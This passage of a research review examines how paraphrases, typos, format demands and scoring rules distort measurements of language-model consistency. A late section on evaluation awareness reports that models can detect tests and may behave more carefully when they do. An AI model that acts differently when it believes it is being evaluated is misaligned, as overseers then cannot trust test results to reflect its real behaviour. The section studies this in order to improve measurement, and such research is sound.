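Step-by-step reasoning reduced the damage only slightly. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on prompts with typos, deleted stop words or extra spaces. These perturbations lowered its score by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 with it, so reasoning reduced the loss by about 15%. (The paper reports 17% because it divides the difference by the smaller loss.) The perturbations also seem to have made the reasoning itself a little worse. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated it 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale.

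Smaller models can gain much more from reasoning. In one test in *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode answered 80.7% of the original questions correctly, but only 52.6% correctly under every wording. With thinking on, the figures were 98.4% and 91.3%. When the model had answered an original correctly, its chance of failing a paraphrase fell from 10.1% to 1.6%. Thinking raised this model's accuracy by almost 18 points, so it was probably unsure about far fewer questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only one point of accuracy from reasoning, which left less room for a gain in consistency.

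Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the Brittlebench figures may not hold for them. A check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) suggests that paraphrases often have little effect. Its prompts ask a model what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these prompts, and 262 rewrites passed two judges. Four models answered each accepted rewrite four times, and their average choices showed no statistically reliable shift. Individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, and the check didn't include typos or other text damage.

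### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues found a much larger effect of rewording. They tested 23 models, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the correct answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and the study scored responses by their word overlap with it. AMEGA requires free-form answers about clinical cases, and an automatic evaluator gives up to 50 points per case. All models ran at temperature zero.

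| Benchmark | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from new sentence structure | Rank agreement, synonyms | Rank agreement, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 of 50 | 0.54 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The last two columns use Kendall's τ, which falls as more pairs of models swap places in the ranking. A τ of 0.98 means that about 1% of pairs swapped, and 0.87 means about 6.5%. MMLU had the largest loss in accuracy, but its ranking barely changed because most models lost a similar amount.

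The synonym result is hard to reconcile with Brittlebench. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in Kostić and colleagues' test. In Brittlebench, paraphrases with new vocabulary lowered the same model's score by an average of 0.83 points over six benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from the models that generated the variants, since Kostić and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B and Brittlebench used GPT-4o. It probably matters more that Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options, turning "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". They report no human check of their variants, so some of the 7.72 points may come from questions that the synonyms damaged.

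They also conclude that larger models are not generally more robust, and on MMLU the drop in score from synonyms grew with model size (the correlation was 0.84). But small models' scores had less room to fall, because guessing between four options already scores 25%. A model that scores 38.8% can lose only about 14 points before it does no better than guessing. Dividing each drop by the model's margin above 25% removes most of the pattern.

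| Model | Original MMLU score | Loss from synonyms | Loss as a share of the margin above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, the larger model in each family did slightly better. The models differ widely, yet all lost about a fifth, as we would expect if the synonyms had spoiled about a fifth of the questions. The models could also share the same weakness. Having people check a few hundred variants would help settle which explanation is right.

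The scoring method affected the SQuAD results too. For the same replies from Llama-3.3-70B, synonyms lowered the share of exact matches by 5.1 points, word overlap by 3.5 points and a score for similarity of meaning by 1.9 points.

### Health

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a model specialised in medical text. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of a tweet, classify a medical abstract by type of disease, and answer questions about a patient's notes. They altered the inputs with typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words, each at three strengths.

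Performance improved, or fell by less than 5%, in 151 of 270 cases (56%). It fell by more than half in 15 cases. The 270 cases count each result several times because the paper scores every condition with three or four measures. Another of its tables counts each combination of model, task, perturbation and strength once, which gives 72 cases. Performance again held steady or improved in 56% of them, but it improved in only 7%, compared with 14% of the 270.

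Deleting words did the most harm, but deletion doesn't preserve a question's meaning. One variant dropped the words "icterus" and "life", leaving a question about how a drug affected "the patient's scleral and overall quality of". Without the deletions, performance held steady or improved in 32 of 48 cases, and it never fell by more than half. Typos and homophones therefore did less harm than the overall figures suggest.

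Even a higher score can be misleading. One abstract discusses cancer of the gallbladder, and its gold answer is "Digestive System Disease". A model labelled the original abstract "Neoplasm" (a tumour), which counted as wrong. When a perturbation altered key words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the gold answer. The perturbation raised the score by hiding evidence for another reasonable answer.

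### Code and mathematics

Romanou and colleagues ran HumanEval and GSM8K on only two models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Originals | Word level | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HumanEval | 37.20 | 0.92 | 30.69 | 17.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HumanEval | 47.56 | 1.83 | 36.79 | 40.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 65.05 | 50.17 | 20.47 | 53.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 53.75 | 50.53 | 49.23 | 65.58 |

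Word-level edits reduced the programming scores almost to zero because the models copied the damage into their code. One reply contained "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but can't run. Spelling and spacing are part of the content in code, so splitting "number" in a program comes closer to changing the correct answer than splitting it in a sentence does. Romanou and colleagues also attribute the drop to broken code rather than faulty reasoning.

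*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026), a study of code generation, avoids this problem. It measures how similar programs are in structure, rather than whether they are correct, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The study gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B programming tasks with typos, synonyms or paraphrases. Each model received every prompt five times at temperature zero.

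Similarity fell fastest with typos, to about 0.3 once they altered 60% of the prompt. It stayed near or above 0.5 with synonyms, however many words changed. The models were most stable on well-known LeetCode exercises, which were probably in their training data, and less stable on exercises published in March 2025. On 22 tasks the researchers wrote themselves, similarity fell below 0.5 after changes to only 10% of the prompt. But two programs written from the same unaltered prompt for those tasks had a similarity of only about 0.7, so the perturbations account for a fall of about 0.2. Two programs can also differ in structure and do the same thing, so a low score does not necessarily mean that either one fails. The stability on old exercises may be partly due to memory, which would make public benchmarks a poor guide to how a model handles new tasks.

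Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K by almost 45 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest unstable reasoning as the cause, but the scores on the original problems point to a possible fault in the scoring. Qwen3-32B got only 65% of the unaltered problems right, while Lai and colleagues measured over 92% for two much smaller Qwen3 models on the same benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose by nearly 12 points when the prompt included a persona or other added text, none of which contained any mathematics that would help. Both results would make sense if the scoring program often failed to recognise correct answers, and if padding and other added text changed how often it did so.

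Stronger evidence about mathematics requires variants that change the problem itself. Han and colleagues paraphrased problems using metaphors, which more than halved one model's accuracy on algebra, and GSM-Symbolic changed the numbers.

### The argument that scoring creates the spread

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring explains most of the sensitivity reported in earlier tests.

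1. Many tests mark replies with a rigid rule, such as a search for "Answer: B".
2. When the instructions change, the form of the reply changes too. The rule then misses more correct answers under some instructions than under others.
3. An LLM judge that sees the question, the gold answer and the reply can recognise a correct answer in any form.
4. With such a judge, most of the difference between instructions disappears.
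5. The sensitivity therefore came largely from the scoring and not from the models.

To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates each. Their most striking case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with the rule and 0.5 percentage points with the LLM judge.

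This case supports a slightly different claim from the second premise. On the multiple-choice tests, the rule took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than searching a written reply. Switching to the LLM judge therefore also changed what was scored, from the model's probabilities to its written answer. The result suggests that these probabilities can be a poor substitute for written answers, which matters for many older tests. But it doesn't show how often a search rule misses a correct reply.

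Results on two other benchmarks address that question more directly. NarrativeQA asks about stories, and its usual scoring rule counts the words that a reply shares with the gold answer. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates was 0.59 with this rule and 0.87 with the LLM judge. MATH has a much better rule, which recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the correlations were 0.959 with that rule and 0.965 with the judge. A rigid rule can therefore exaggerate models' sensitivity to the template, but a careful one works about as well as an LLM judge.

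The judge also didn't stabilise every ranking. On GPQA, Hua and colleagues could apply the probability rule only to the four open models. The correlation between rankings of those four rose from 0.15 with the rule to 0.50 with the judge. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.15.

### What the human labels show

Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the replies, which tests the conclusion without a rule or an LLM judge. For each benchmark, they took one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. If the model's sensitivity came only from scoring, the human marks should hardly change from one template to the next.

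| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | Both | 73% |

Hua and colleagues describe these rates as notably high, but the rates also mean that on 27% of the questions, at least one change of template turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. On GPQA, this happened for almost half the questions. The true inconsistency is probably higher, because a model that switched from one wrong answer to another got the same mark.

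Requiring the same mark from all 12 templates is strict, and a larger share of questions would pass with fewer templates. The paper's agreement statistic (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81) is less strict, and implies that two randomly chosen templates lead to different marks on at most about 9% of questions. That is small enough for many uses, but the disagreement comes from the models, so better scoring would not remove it.

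The human marks are also consistent with the tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge. Average accuracy can stay within half a point while 14% of questions change between right and wrong, because the changes mostly cancel out. So the objection holds against claims about average scores and, on some benchmarks, claims about rankings, but it doesn't show that a model answers each question consistently.

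The result also covers only some perturbations. The 12 templates changed the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer, but not the questions themselves. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing between two sets of instructions, but it provides no evidence about what happens when users make typos or phrase a question differently.

### Lost answers in Brittlebench

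Brittlebench also uses a rule. On the multiple-choice tests, the model must put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, and a program reads only what is inside the tag. If the model discusses the question correctly but omits the tag, the program has no answer to read.

Some scores are so low that many of the answers were probably unreadable. When the prompt included solved examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.13% on the originals, 16.16% with a persona and 10.67% with quotation marks. Picking letters at random would score between 20% and 25%. To score 10.67%, the model must have either systematically avoided the correct answers, which is unlikely, or failed to give a readable answer more than half the time. The paper's headline result, 21.87% with quotation marks and no examples, is also slightly below chance on most of these tests. Much of that 21-point drop is therefore probably due to answers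 in the wrong format.

The analysis of step-by-step reasoning allows a rough check for Claude Opus 4.5, because it leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. In that analysis, the model scored 92% on the original questions without reasoning, compared with 78.64% in the main results. Typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces lowered its score by 2.79 points on average, compared with 5.11 in the main results. Unreadable answers may explain much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the analysis pools individual questions. Pooling gives more weight to large benchmarks such as MMLU, where typos lowered the model's score by only about 2%, according to the paper's introduction.

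Missing tags might also help explain why GPT-5 scored lower on the originals than Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. So might the fact that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues could help separate these causes by publishing the share of unreadable replies for each model and perturbation, along with a second set of scores from an LLM judge.

### When the format is the failure

Losing the required format can also cause problems outside testing. Suppose a company uses a model to sort emails, and its software accepts only the single word "complaint" or "question". The software can't use a reply that begins "This looks like a customer who is unhappy with...", even if the reply is correct, though a person reading it in a chat window would have no trouble.

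Liu and Meng (2026) measured this kind of failure directly in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts, which were of four types, and ran all 900 prompts through five small models from 2025 at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often replied to the variants in conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word, and about 78% contained no permitted answer.

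These two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no replies with a wrong label. Small models surely chose the wrong label at times, so the 22% may be the share of replies with any permitted label, right or wrong. Either way, most replies did not follow the required format. The type of task predicted these format failures better than the choice of model did.

A model that replies with a paragraph has failed to follow an instruction only if the variant kept the request for a one-word answer. If the rewrite dropped or weakened that request, a longer reply is reasonable. Checks that a variant preserves the original prompt's meaning therefore have to cover the required format as well as the question.

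*PromptPort* (2026) handles the two failures by reporting two scores. Its models extract details about cameras and lenses from text and return them as JSON, a structured format that software can read. Only replies that are valid without changes count toward the first score. For the second, a program removes any text around the JSON and makes other preset corrections before checking the content.

| | Reply as written | After correcting the format |
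|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 |
| Gap between the best and worst models | 0.569 | 0.499 |

Format errors hid a good deal of what Qwen-7B could do, but correcting those the program could repair closed only about an eighth of the gap between the best and worst models tested. The test compares models rather than variants of a prompt, but scores from before and after correction would also be useful in a consistency test. A developer can use the score before correction to see how often the software will break, while the score after correction is closer to what a human reader would experience.

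### LLM judges as unstable scorers

A rigid rule at least makes the same mistake every time. Replacing it with an LLM judge introduces another model whose answers depend on wording. Subasic and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts can change when someone paraphrases its instructions.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) includes a similar check on a model that labels work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three new versions of the instructions, and the labeller applied them to 1,000 tasks. Its labels matched the original ones in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases. Most changes were small, and on a finer scale of exposure at least 96% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. With a yes-or-no label, even a small move across the dividing line counts as a complete reversal.

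Changes of this size would be serious in a consistency test. If a model's answers flip 5% of the time and rewording the judge's instructions changes 13% of its verdicts, two research teams with slightly different instructions could report very different results for the same replies. Keeping the instructions fixed makes a test easier to repeat, but the result still depends on the wording the team happened to choose.

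The risk is much smaller when the judge only compares a reply with a gold answer. Hua and colleagues scored answers to ARC-Challenge with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each of the seven models' average scores differed by less than one point between the judges. Both judges also agreed closely with people. Most of the tasks in Subasic and colleagues' study had no gold answer, so the judge had to assess quality, which leaves more room for interpretation.

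Even on ARC-Challenge, one model's measured sensitivity to the template depended on the judge. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across the 12 templates was half a point when GPT-4o-mini marked its answers and two points when Gemini marked them itself.

Testers can avoid some of this by scoring answers with a program wherever they have a fixed form, as in multiple-choice tests and most mathematics, and by counting unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. For open-ended answers, they can run the judge with several versions of its instructions and compare a sample of its verdicts with human marks. AMEGA, the clinical benchmark, needs this kind of check because a language model awards its points, and synonyms lowered scores by only 1.25 points out of 50.

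## How synthetic text distorts the measurement

A consistency test can mislead even when every variant keeps the original meaning and the scoring program makes no mistakes. A paraphrase from a language model may be clearer than what a user would write, while a random typo may be worse than the ones people make. Fifty variants may contain only two or three different wordings. The choice of questions and a model's memory of them can also distort the result.

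### Paraphrases in a model's own style

The paraphrases in Brittlebench, all written by GPT-4o, did little harm to most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to free rewording, or that paraphrasing may have made the questions easier. The questions could be easier because a language model replaces unusual wording with standard wording, or because models do better on text that a model wrote. If paraphrasing did make the questions easier, the test overstates how consistent a model will be when people phrase the questions.

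Paraphrasers tidy text, sometimes because they are instructed to. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* prompted GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way" while rewording them. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) used language models to rewrite real user messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to make the users' needs clearer. The chatbots' replies improved, but because the rewrites were meant to clarify, this shows only that rewording can help.

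Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy, depending on which model writes the paraphrases. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase the same 31,610 multiple-choice questions, then tested Llama-3.1-8B on the original questions and both sets of paraphrases. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Original | Gemini's paraphrase | Claude's paraphrase |
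|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Maths | 59.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

With Gemini as the only generator, a researcher would report that paraphrasing costs this model 5.9 points on maths. With Claude, the loss would be 1.5 points. (Both generators saw the correct answer while they rewrote the question, so some paraphrases may hint at it.)

To check whether models favour text in their own style, a tester needs to test several models on text from several generators, in every combination. For example, models A and B could each paraphrase the same questions, and both could then answer both sets.

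| | A's paraphrases | B's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 76% |
| Model B | 74% | 72% |

Both models score higher on A's paraphrases than on B's, A by 4 points and B by 2. Let e be how much easier A's paraphrases are, and b the bonus a model gets on its own text. We need both models' scores to separate these effects. Since e + b = 4 and e − b = 2, e is 3 points and b is 1 point.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) covers only two of these four cells. Mistral-7B answered questions paraphrased by Qwen2.5-7B, and vice versa, so that neither model could benefit from its own style. Accuracy on school science questions fell by 6 to 10 points. Mistral had the largest drop, on the easier question set, but the design can't show whether Mistral is more fragile or Qwen writes worse paraphrases.

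In a translation study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts into English, and an independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked higher on its own texts than on the others', by 0.12 places out of three for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked its own translations first.

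This may be because each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled another model's texts. Repetition may also contribute, since about 22% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did.

Models' writing habits may have a smaller effect in ordinary consistency tests. Xu and colleagues chose languages that the models write poorly, and they consider such habits minimal in widely used languages. Their models also wrote new texts, which leaves more room for habit than rewording a fixed question does. The same limit applies to *Silencer* (2025), which reports that models generally score better on benchmarks they generated themselves, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. Brittlebench contains weak evidence against the idea that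 models do better on text from a related model. GPT-5 lost more accuracy than any other model on paraphrases by GPT-4o, which is from the same company.

Machine-written text isn't the whole cause of inconsistency. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested models on instructions paraphrased by people, with 7 to 12 versions per task, and found inconsistencies similar to those with automatic paraphrases. People wrote these paraphrases after the models were trained, so the paraphrases couldn't have been in the training data. However, the models were older, and the test paraphrased instructions rather than questions.

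Two generators can also produce similar results on average but different results on particular topics. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compared controlled paraphrases with unconstrained ones on BBQ, a test of social bias. The average changes in accuracy were comparable, but the results differed on questions about age and physical appearance.

Human paraphrases of the same questions would show whether machine wording is easier for models. To find out why, a tester could ask people to write two versions of each question, one in their own words and one in plain textbook English. If models do as well on the plain human version as on GPT-4o's, the advantage comes from clear wording rather than machine authorship.

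### Typos that people don't make

A random typo generator can put any letter anywhere, but people mostly hit a neighbouring key, miss a letter or swap two letters, and they rarely get the first letter of a word wrong. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator, MulTypo, that follows these patterns.

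The program picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because long words have more typos. It then picks a letter position, never the first and more often a late one than an early one. It replaces, deletes or transposes letters with a probability of 28.25% each, and inserts one with a probability of 15.25%. A replacement must come from the key immediately to the left or right of the original. A transposition must involve letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, as in "furioulsy". The program doesn't change numbers, whether they are written as digits or words, which makes the noise slightly less realistic but keeps the gold answer valid.

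People judged whether sentences with typos looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 out of 15 from a generator that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of 12 languages, all except Arabic.

When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B both kinds of typo at the same rates, its average score was lower with the random ones on all five tasks. The gap was statistically significant at every rate for reading comprehension and maths, but at no rate for general knowledge or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the gap arises because the model had seen human typos in its training data. Random typos therefore tend to make a model look more fragile than it would be with real users, at least on some tasks.

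The number of typos a generator adds probably matters as much as their kind. In a 20-word question, MulTypo at its lowest setting makes 2 typos. Brittlebench's much heavier settings alter about 25 letters in a question of that length, if the words average five letters. The human raters found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, even with MulTypo.

In a short question, different typo rates can produce the same number of typos. Perçin and colleagues changed 10% or 25% of the words in each query, using neighbouring keys. Their example for 10% ends in "take plac" and the one for 25% ends in "takr place", and each contains one typo.

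None of these rates comes from counting typos in real messages to chatbots. Those typos would differ from the errors people make while typing, because people fix some mistakes and phones fix others automatically. They would also depend on the device. *KeySense* (2026) studied people who type on a touchscreen with all ten fingers resting on it. Their errors were mostly slips to a nearby key and extra letters from resting fingers, whereas extra letters are the rarest error in MulTypo. Few people type this way, but the result shows that one mix of errors can't represent all users.

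Artificial noise can also understate a model's fragility by leaving out mistakes that people make. Autocorrect and dictation often produce a correctly spelled wrong word, and a generator that only misspells words will never produce one. Tran's replacement of "of" with "off" is closer to this kind of error.

A tester can avoid guessing what real mistakes look like by starting with real messages that contain them and having a person correct each message. The corrected copy is then the synthetic half of the pair, and the original keeps the mistakes its writer made. If random typos at the same rate flip more answers than these natural mistakes do, the excess comes from how the typos were generated.

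### Many variants, few wordings

If a language model writes ten paraphrases of one question, nine may share a sentence structure, as Han and colleagues' two versions of the DVD problem did.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, measure this kind of repetition with a score called distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number:

distinct-n = unique n-word sequences / all n-word sequences.

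The question "What distance does a train cover in 3 hours at 60 km per hour?" has 13 pairs of neighbouring words, and so does the same question with "travel" in place of "cover". Only 15 of the 26 pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 15/26, or 0.58. Adding a third version with "go" lowers it to 17/39, or 0.44. Zhu and colleagues found that a dataset became less diverse as they replaced more of its questions with repeated paraphrases of a few. Their dataset was for training, but the same arithmetic applies to a test.

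Near copies usually make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model answers "180 km" whenever a question starts with the distance and "20 km" whenever it starts with the speed. If a generator writes nine variants that start with the distance and one that starts with the speed, pairwise agreement is (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.80. With five of each, pairwise agreement for the same model is (5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / 90 = 0.44.

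The number of variants also exaggerates the precision of the result. If the variants fall into groups that always get the same answer, and s is a group's share of the variants, the effective number of wordings is

1 / Σ s².

If nine of ten variants share one structure and the tenth uses another, the effective number of wordings is only 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. An even split between the two structures raises it to 2. Ten typo variants of a short question also have little variety, because an eight-word query has few places for a single typo.

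Checking each variant against its original won't reveal near copies, since ten of them can all be faithful to it. The tester has to compare the variants with one another, merge those that differ by only a word or two, and recalculate agreement. If agreement falls, the near copies were inflating it. Taking one paraphrase from each of five generators or people, instead of five from one, should also give a wider range of wordings for the same number of test runs.

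### Keeping the questions that flipped

Researchers who want a difficult test often keep the questions on which a model was inconsistent. Some of those questions got in by luck.

Suppose 1,000 questions each have a 5% chance of flipping on any run because of repeat-run noise. After one run, about 50 have flipped, and the researcher keeps only those, so the flip rate on this set is 100%. The researcher then trains the model with a method that has no effect and runs the 50 questions again. This time only two or three flip, about 5%. The training appears to have cut the flip rate from 100% to 5%, but the rate across all 1,000 questions would have been about 5% both before and after.

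Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real weaknesses make it less extreme. Suppose 40 questions always flip and the other 960 flip by chance 5% of the time. The researcher keeps 40 + 48 = 88 questions. On a second run of the untouched model, the 40 flip again, along with about 2 of the 48, so the rate falls from 100% to 48%. In general, if q is a question's chance of flipping on any run, the expected rate on the second run is

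average of q² / average of q,

because a question must flip once to enter the set and again to count.

Choi selected the questions in RoParQ based on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The model answered each question in three wordings, with the answer options in eight different orders for each wording. A wording passed if all eight answers were right. Choi kept the 10,274 of 31,610 questions on which one or two of the three wordings passed.

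This rule can select questions even if the wording has no effect. If each of the 24 prompts had an independent 5% chance of a wrong answer, a wording would pass all eight of its prompts with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. One or two of the three wordings would then pass with probability 1 − 0.66³ − 0.34³, or about 67%. The actual errors weren't independent, since Choi kept only a third of the questions. Still, one wording passing while another fails is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

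Choi then trained three models to compare paraphrases before answering, and tested them on a held-out part of the selected questions. The table shows the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, in percentage points, converted back from Choi's logarithmic scale. A lower number means a more consistent model.

| Model | General knowledge, before | After | Maths, before | After |
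|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Before training, Llama looks far less consistent than Mistral, although it is more accurate on both subjects. We should expect that gap, since the questions were chosen because Llama had answered them inconsistently. Llama also improved most, by about 6 points on each subject. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved by 2.0 and 0.7 points on general knowledge. On maths, Qwen improved by 1.0 point and Mistral got worse.

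Selection may not explain all of the difference. Choi ran Llama at temperature zero, so an exact rerun would have repeated most of its answers, including the flips. But the trained models had new weights and a new prompt, and either change can flip an answer that was nearly tied with another. Holding out some of the selected questions doesn't help, because luck affected their selection too. A fair test would include unselected questions and would also run the untrained Llama with the new prompt.

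Selecting test questions can also distort model rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed questions that were easy for a strong model. The remaining sets were harder, but the models' ranking changed, with large random variation as the filtering model got stronger. The filter also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed.

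A generator can do the selecting itself. One of the paraphrasers in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) learned to write paraphrases that provoke errors. The failure rate with such a generator tells us how often a deliberate search finds a harmful wording, which matters for security but isn't the rate that ordinary users would see. (In the paper's human check, the consistency score for single paraphrases was 83%, so changed meanings may account for some of the failures.)

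### Familiar questions and recognisable tests

A model that has seen a public test question in training may answer the original from memory and fail on a paraphrase. The drop in score then comes partly from losing the memorized answer, so it overstates the model's sensitivity to wording. Navarro Carranza suspected this in the results for Mistral and Qwen but didn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data.

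There is direct evidence, from tests on books, that models can tell a text they have seen from a paraphrase of it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether models could distinguish original passages from versions reworded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o did notably well. To check whether Claude's style gave the paraphrases away, the study repeated the test on 1,280 paragraphs with two other paraphrasers, from the Gemma and Qwen families. The tested models ranked in the same order, and their scores were equal or higher. Consistency tests could include the same check with little extra work.

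Memorisation can also make a model seem more consistent than it would on new questions. The model may still recognise a well-known question with two typos and recall the answer. This may have happened with the LeetCode exercises in Paleyes and colleagues' study.

Questions written after the model's training can help separate the effect of memorization from the effect of wording. Suppose paraphrasing lowers accuracy from 90% to 82% on public questions and from 80% to 78% on new ones. If the two sets are otherwise alike, wording accounts for 2 of the 8 points lost on the public questions and memorization for the other 6.

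A model may also detect that it is being tested even if it has not seen the question before, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) recounts an early sign from Claude 3 Opus, which wrote during a search task that a sentence might have been inserted "to test if I was paying attention". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to six models. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This means it would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

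The wording of a prompt may be enough to reveal that it is a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the instructions stated that the users were real, yet the models still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. The paper concludes that the language of the prompts can override such a statement. An estimate near 50% could also mean that the model cannot tell either way, so the results are better evidence that the models were uncertain than that they recognized a test.

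*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a list of signs that a prompt is a test, including rigid formatting, such as lettered options, and recognition of a famous benchmark. It compares GSM8K problems with WildChat messages, which differ in subject and tone as well as purpose, so a model might tell them apart just by noticing schoolbook maths. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a paper by Viliana Devbunova whose title raises the possibility that evaluation awareness is just format sensitivity. If so, part of what looks like awareness is the same sensitivity to layout that consistency tests measure. The first paper's title indicates that larger models rely more on context, so removing the lettered options may not disguise a test from them.

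These experiments compare test prompts with ordinary use, not originals with their misspelled or paraphrased variants, so they don't show how perturbations affect whether a model recognizes a test. Such recognition could distort measured consistency in either direction. If a model takes extra care whenever it detects a test, and all the variants look like tests, it will seem more consistent than it is with users. But if the clean original looks like a test and the misspelled variant looks like a real message, the model may answer them differently for that reason, and the tester will attribute the difference to the typo.

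A tester could measure separately how well a model recognizes originals and variants as tests. *EvalDetectBench* measures this recognition by asking models directly. It adjusts the questions to each model, because a fixed set can underestimate awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. It treats unprompted remarks about being tested as only a lower bound, since models that don't write out their reasoning make them less than 1% of the time.

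### A design that separates these effects

One experiment could measure most of these distortions. It would start with 600 questions, half from public benchmarks and half newly written. A person and three language models from different companies would each paraphrase every question, and the models tested would include those three. The experiment would also need about 300 real user messages containing mistakes, each with a corrected copy.

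| Comparison | Distortion it would expose |
|---|---|
| Every generator's paraphrases, answered by every model | Easier wording from one generator, or a bonus for a model's own style |
| Human and machine paraphrases of the same questions | Machine wording that is easier or harder than human wording |
| Natural mistakes and random typos at the same rate | Unrealistic noise |
| Agreement before and after merging near copies | Repeated wordings |
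| Public and new questions | Memory of the originals |
| Recognition of originals and of variants as tests | Answers that change because the prompt looks like a test |

As in the search for the worst perturbation, the tester would make every choice using one random half of the questions and messages and report results only from the other half. Nobody would remove a question from the reported half because of how a model answered it. A developer who also trains on synthetic variants should leave the variants from at least one generator out of training, for reasons given in the next section.

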